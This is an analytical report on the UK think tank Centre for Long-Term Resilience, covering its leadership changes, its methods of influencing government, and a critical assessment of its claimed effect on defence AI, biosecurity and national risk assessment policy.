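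CLTR never appointed a head of climate policy. Its 2021 advert did not include climate change among its focus areas, although the EA Forum entry still called it a current focus in a version with funding figures from June 2022, months after CLTR had begun hiring for its other subjects. No CLTR document records a decision to drop climate change. The most likely explanation is the one CLTR gave in 2021 for concentrating on AI and biosecurity, that they received much less attention from policymakers. With money for four hires, CLTR could have added little to a field that already had large charities and teams of civil servants. Better risk management would also bring some benefit to climate policy. CLTR did have knowledge of the subject, since Overödder had worked in climate research and as a sustainability consultant.

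### Changes at the top

Mercer remained chief executive throughout, but the people around him changed. Dannreuther led CLTR's work with academics, on institutional decision-making and on communicating extreme risks, according to her profile at Cambridge's CSER, *Sophie Dannreuther*. By 2024 her title was Founder, Director and Head of External Affairs. She left the board on 31 December 2024. The public register gives no reason and covers only her directorship, so it does not show whether she also stopped working for CLTR that day.

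Overödder took on much of the formal authority. She had risen to Chief of Staff by 2024 and joined the board on 20 November, six weeks before Dannreuther left it. That day she also became a "person with significant control", the register's term for someone with a large share of the votes or similar power over a company. By July 2025 her title was Director of CLTR.

By then, all three outside directors from 2020 had left: Leung in December 2022, Nelson in May 2023 and Bowerman in February 2024. Richard Parr of the Good Food Institute Europe and Anna Joy-Rickard of the Tony Blair Institute joined in the second half of 2023, and Piers Millett, another contributor to *Future Proof*, joined on the same day as Overödder. Nelson's departure avoided the awkward arrangement of a staff member supervising the chief executive as a director, but Overödder's appointment created it.

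Hamish Hobbs succeeded Whittlestone as leader of the AI policy unit in 2025 or later, with the new title of Director of AI Policy. An advert in May 2025 still placed the unit under a Head of AI Policy. On 23 July, according to its *News* page, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advertised for a Director of AI Policy at more than £100,000, reporting to Overödder, and hoped to finish hiring by mid-September. The Centre for the Governance of AI's profile *Hamish Hobbs* names him as the director. Neither Whittlestone's last day nor Hobbs's first is on record, so there may have been a gap between them. Hobbs had earlier been a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, and then advised the OECD's foresight unit on emerging global risks while at a firm called Longview, according to the OECD's *Hamish Hobbs*.

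### Fast, and easily weakened

Ginns and Dannreuther could answer a government strategy in two days partly because few people had to agree on the text. A large institute would often need longer than that to clear a statement. Small units can also change subject quickly, and CLTR advertises for people who can cope with "frequently pivoting".

Much of a specialist's value to CLTR comes from knowing which official is drafting what, and from being someone that official will call. When a specialist leaves, a successor can read the old papers but has to rebuild those relationships. Hiring can also take longer than a government consultation. CLTR posted its biosecurity adverts on 18 December 2025 and aimed to make offers by the end of February, ten weeks later, after which new hires would still have to work their notice periods.

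Some units could cope with losing someone better than others. Rose worked in biosecurity both before and after Nelson arrived. The AI unit had Shane, who was still at CLTR in 2026 as a senior policy manager for loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction. In July 2026 CLTR also began building a pool of contractors for both subjects. Risk management looks the most vulnerable. The 2024 team page listed only Ginns under that heading, and between April 2025 and October 2026 CLTR's news page advertised jobs in AI, biosecurity, operations, fundraising and communications, but none in his unit.

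## How it sought influence in government and how to check the results

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) does most of its work out of public view. In spring 2024 it described "much of our current work" as workshops, briefings and reports for the government. Its consultation responses, evidence to Parliament and newspaper articles are public.

| Method | Example | What CLTR gains | What outsiders can see |
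| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private advice | Advice to DSIT teams on regulating the most advanced AI | A say before ministers commit themselves in public | Little beyond CLTR's word that it gave the advice |
| Comments on drafts | Feedback on parts of the Defence AI Strategy | The chance to change particular words | The final text, but not the draft or the comments |
| Consultation responses | Evidence to the 2022 Future of Compute Review | A formal place in the process | CLTR's submission |
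| Evidence to Parliament | Oral evidence to a Lords inquiry on engineering biology | Standing, and a chance to shape a report that government has to answer | The written evidence and usually a transcript |
| Newspaper articles | Pieces in the *Financial Times* and Times Red Box | Attention from politicians and other think tanks | The whole argument, but not who acted on it |

Private advice is probably the most valuable of these, because officials can accept a point while a strategy is still in draft without announcing that they have changed their minds. Changing the strategy after a minister has published it looks like admitting an error. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but not of most officials' meetings. Outsiders therefore have a much better chance of confirming CLTR's roundtable with the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, before the Seoul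 AI summit of May 2024 than of confirming its regular advice to her department.

CLTR's office in Whitehall makes it easy to meet officials at short notice, and its non-partisan stance lets it talk to both sides. In the months before the July 2024 election, it advised the Conservative government and also briefed Labour representatives on the "three lines" model of risk management. This stance also gives CLTR reason to criticise gently, since it needs every minister's goodwill. Its published responses to government documents tend to praise them before listing what is missing, so the praise is weak evidence of how far CLTR got what it wanted.

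CLTR has also argued for placing experts inside government. Ord and colleagues proposed a British version of TechCongress, an American scheme that places technologists with lawmakers. The British scheme would have put AI experts in Parliament and the civil service, and a separate fund would have helped agencies pay for more. An expert on the staff can follow a document through every draft, which an outside adviser can rarely do. But the public seldom learns which parts the expert wrote, and if a think tank or donor arranged the placement, it may be unclear whom the expert serves.

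Government is responsible for much of the secrecy, which a House of Lords committee criticised in its December 2021 report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. Nine expert groups examined parts of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), but details such as their membership were not readily available. The committee found that officials sought outside challenge only on an ad hoc basis. CLTR's way of working suits that system and makes CLTR's own results hard to check.

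### A test for claims of influence

Four questions help to judge a claim that CLTR changed a policy:

1. Did CLTR recommend the change beforehand?
2. Did government adopt it, or only something similar?
3. Did others press for it too?
4. Does an official or independent source credit CLTR?

If CLTR recommended something and the government then did it, that shows only that they agreed. When several bodies asked for the same thing, any or none of them might have persuaded officials. Relying on documents can also understate CLTR's influence, because it may have persuaded officials in a private meeting and have no written proof.

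Founders Pledge lists three policy changes to which it says CLTR contributed.

| Change | CLTR asked beforehand | Government adopted it | Others asked too | Credit from outside CLTR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence AI Strategy, 2022 | Yes, partly in private | In part | Yes | Founders Pledge |
| Biological Security Strategy, 2023 | Yes | In part | Yes, including a parliamentary committee | Founders Pledge |
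| NSRA horizon of five years | Not in *Future Proof* | Yes, for non-malicious risks | Government had already commissioned a review of the question | Founders Pledge |

The last column counts for little, because Founders Pledge recommends CLTR to donors and passes money to it.

### The Defence AI Strategy

The Ministry of Defence published its AI strategy in June 2022. A week later, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues wrote in *The UK Defence AI Strategy* that they had commented on parts of the ministry's earlier drafts. They listed commitments that "reflect our recommendations", including new methods of testing AI and international leadership on its safe use.

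The most distinctive of these is about extreme risks. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) promises to consider "extreme and even existential risks which may arise", in both its executive summary and its chapter on global AI development. This is the vocabulary of CLTR and the university centres, and defence planners would probably not have chosen it by themselves, so it is the best evidence that someone from this field influenced the text. But only one of the response's seven authors, Jess Whittlestone, worked for CLTR. Five were at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and one was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, so any credit belongs to the whole group.

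On nuclear weapons, CLTR got less than it wanted. *Future Proof* had asked the ministry for a credible commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications. The strategy promises human political control of the weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That wording would allow AI in, say, a warning or communications system, as long as a political leader decided whether to fire. *Future Proof* had cited a proposal closer to this wording, from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, for the American government to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. *Future Proof* had also asked Britain to lead internationally, and the ministry did urge other nuclear states to make a similar commitment.

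CLTR had also wanted regular stress-testing of AI systems, and the ministry promised a centre to assess their vulnerabilities. CLTR wanted clear responsibility for risks too, but according to the strategy, there is "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". In their response, Whittlestone and colleagues suggested the three lines model and an advisory panel on extreme risks, which they offered to support.

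The strategy's executive summary and its passage on extreme risks name no outside adviser. The UK Ministry of Defence attributes its understanding of AI trends mainly to its own science programme and "engagement with the wider expert community", which could include CLTR and many others. Founders Pledge told donors that the ministry had adopted many of CLTR's recommendations, a stronger claim than CLTR made with the word "reflect". CLTR probably helped to get extreme risks into the strategy, but it is much less clear that CLTR changed how the ministry uses AI.

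### The Biological Security Strategy

*Future Proof* called in June 2021 for one body to cover all biological threats, but pressure for a better biosecurity policy had begun earlier. In December 2020 Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy found "a striking absence of strategic leadership" and called for a national centre for biosecurity. The government replied in March 2021. It did not accept the recommendation, but said it was working out who should be responsible for biosecurity in the long term. It had also announced a review of its 2018 strategy.

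Ord and colleagues also made more distinctive requests, including one for a Biosecurity Leadership Council to bring together government, scientists and business. The 2023 strategy announced a UK Biosecurity Leadership Council. The matching name may reflect their influence, but it could also have come from Britain's existing Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, which they had offered as a model.

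A closer match appears in the UK government's progress report on the strategy, which covers June 2023 to June 2025. In a passage he signed, the minister Pat McFadden praises metagenomic sequencing for its potential to identify "new, unexpected pathogens in the first few patients who become infected". *Future Proof* contains the same eleven words, and both documents add "rather than months later". Whoever drafted McFadden's text had probably read *Future Proof*, or something derived from it.

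This shows that CLTR's language reached a minister, but not that its policy did. *Future Proof* recommended a £3 million software prize, whereas McFadden's text describes sequencing as an existing British strength.

Founders Pledge says that CLTR assisted the Cabinet Office with the new strategy, which "relied on CLTR's expertise and network", but it does not say which recommendations the government adopted. This is still the most convincing of the three claims, because CLTR had made specific proposals in public two years earlier, and a name and a sentence from them appeared in government documents.

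### From two years to five

The NSRA estimates the chance that a "reasonable worst-case scenario" will happen at least once within a set period. The length of the period matters because a disaster with a 1% chance each year has about a 2% chance of happening within two years and nearly 5% within five. A longer period also gives officials a reason to start preparations that take more than two years.

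The change was narrower than Founders Pledge's description suggests. The trade publication Professional Security noted that it applied only to non-malicious risks such as pandemics, not to attacks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* welcomed the change without claiming any part in it. The response also asked for a horizon of 15 to 25 years for slower-moving "chronic" risks. *Future Proof* had criticised the NSRA's methods but had not proposed a five-year period.

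The Royal Academy of Engineering has a stronger claim. Its *Building resilience* says the Cabinet Office commissioned the academy to review the NSRA's methods in January 2021, five months before *Future Proof* came out. The academy interviewed people who manage large risks and studied 17 cases from government, industry and elsewhere. One theme was the timescale for assessing a risk, which the academy argued should depend on how sensitive the risk is to technological and social change. The academy says the government implemented many of its recommendations in the 2021/22 round. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* also says the findings fed into changes to the 2023 NSRA, though Sheffield employs Joan Cordiner, the engineer who led the review. None of this proves that the academy proposed exactly five years.

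The Lords committee applied public pressure. It received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses, according to CSIC, a Cambridge infrastructure research centre whose founding head sat on the committee. Several witnesses, including David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, who study risk communication at Cambridge, shared the CLTR founders' complaint about short-term politics. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office unit behind the NSRA, told the committee that finding independent challenge was "probably our highest priority for the next round".

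In March 2022 the UK government agreed with the "spirit" of the committee's report in its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). In January 2023 a minister told peers that the new NSRA had involved "a great deal of external challenge this time", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). The remark could cover CLTR, but it fits the academy at least as well.

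Officials also had their own precedent for a longer horizon. The UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*, on an early version of the NSRA, describes priorities for the next five years and an approach that looked 20 years ahead. The 2015 version also focused on five years. CLTR may have argued for the longer horizon in private, but this is the weakest of the three claims.

Founders Pledge links the horizon to a new government exercise to identify chronic risks. CLTR commented on draft assessments in 2024, which shows that it had access once the exercise was running, but not whether CLTR helped to start it.

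### Summits, an election and an AI bill

In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, confirmed that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park that November. The joint guide to AI risk from CLTR and the Alan Turing Institute, by Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), came out in August, in time for officials preparing the summit to use it, but it is less clear whether they did. According to Longterm Wiki, CLTR's 2023 annual report documents contributions to the summit, but that claim comes from a machine-written summary. In its notice for the annual report, CLTR calls 2023 "a pivotal year" and praises Britain's leadership on AI safety but does not mention the summit.

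CLTR's part in the next summit, in Seoul, is better documented, though again by CLTR itself. Besides the ministerial roundtable, it commented before the summit on the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an expert review of the evidence.

Labour won the July 2024 election having promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. CLTR had intended its brief for DSIT that spring partly to inform future regulation. In September 2025 it went further with a report on AI emergencies, linked to the promised AI bill. According to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker's summary from the law firm Burges Salmon, CLTR warned that government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis and that existing safeguards relied heavily on companies' voluntary commitments. In 2021, by contrast, all of CLTR's AI recommendations had concerned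 the state's own conduct. A second report, on Britain's role in international AI governance, followed in December 2025, according to Longterm Wiki.

CLTR also gave evidence to the Covid-19 Inquiry. The inquiry's first report, in July 2024, recommended an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness and the use of "red teams" to challenge official plans. *Future Proof* had proposed something close to both, but many of the Lords committee's witnesses had also wanted an independent body to challenge the government's risk assessments, and Spiegelhalter had called for a red team. The inquiry's conclusions support CLTR's diagnosis but are poor evidence of its influence.

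### The case for CLTR and an objection

Founders Pledge argues for funding CLTR partly because of Britain's importance. The country has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and the world's sixth-largest economy, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in London. Other countries may also copy good British policies. Founders Pledge adds that CLTR has a "proven track record" of changing British policy and could do more with more staff.

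Calling the three cases "proven" is too strong, but a donor doesn't need proof. CLTR costs a few million pounds a year, and a modest increase in the chance of a better pandemic or AI policy could be worth that. How likely each change would have been without CLTR matters more to a donor, and Founders Pledge's profile doesn't estimate this. Over the five-year horizon, each change was probably quite likely even without CLTR.

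CLTR's links to effective altruism are open to the political objection that a small network with shared donors gets a private hearing and draws officials' attention towards speculative disasters and away from present harms. CLTR says it mainly takes from the movement a focus on problems that are important, neglected and tractable. It also names social justice and private-sector risk management as inspirations, and says it tries to reflect the ideas and values of "everyone working in the field".

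CLTR also works on current problems. In spring 2024 it published a paper on AI and disinformation and advised MPs on the government's own use of AI. This work answers only part of the objection, which is also about access. CLTR could address that concern by publishing its comments on a draft once the final version is out, except where the material is classified. Outsiders could then compare the comments with the final version and judge what CLTR had changed.
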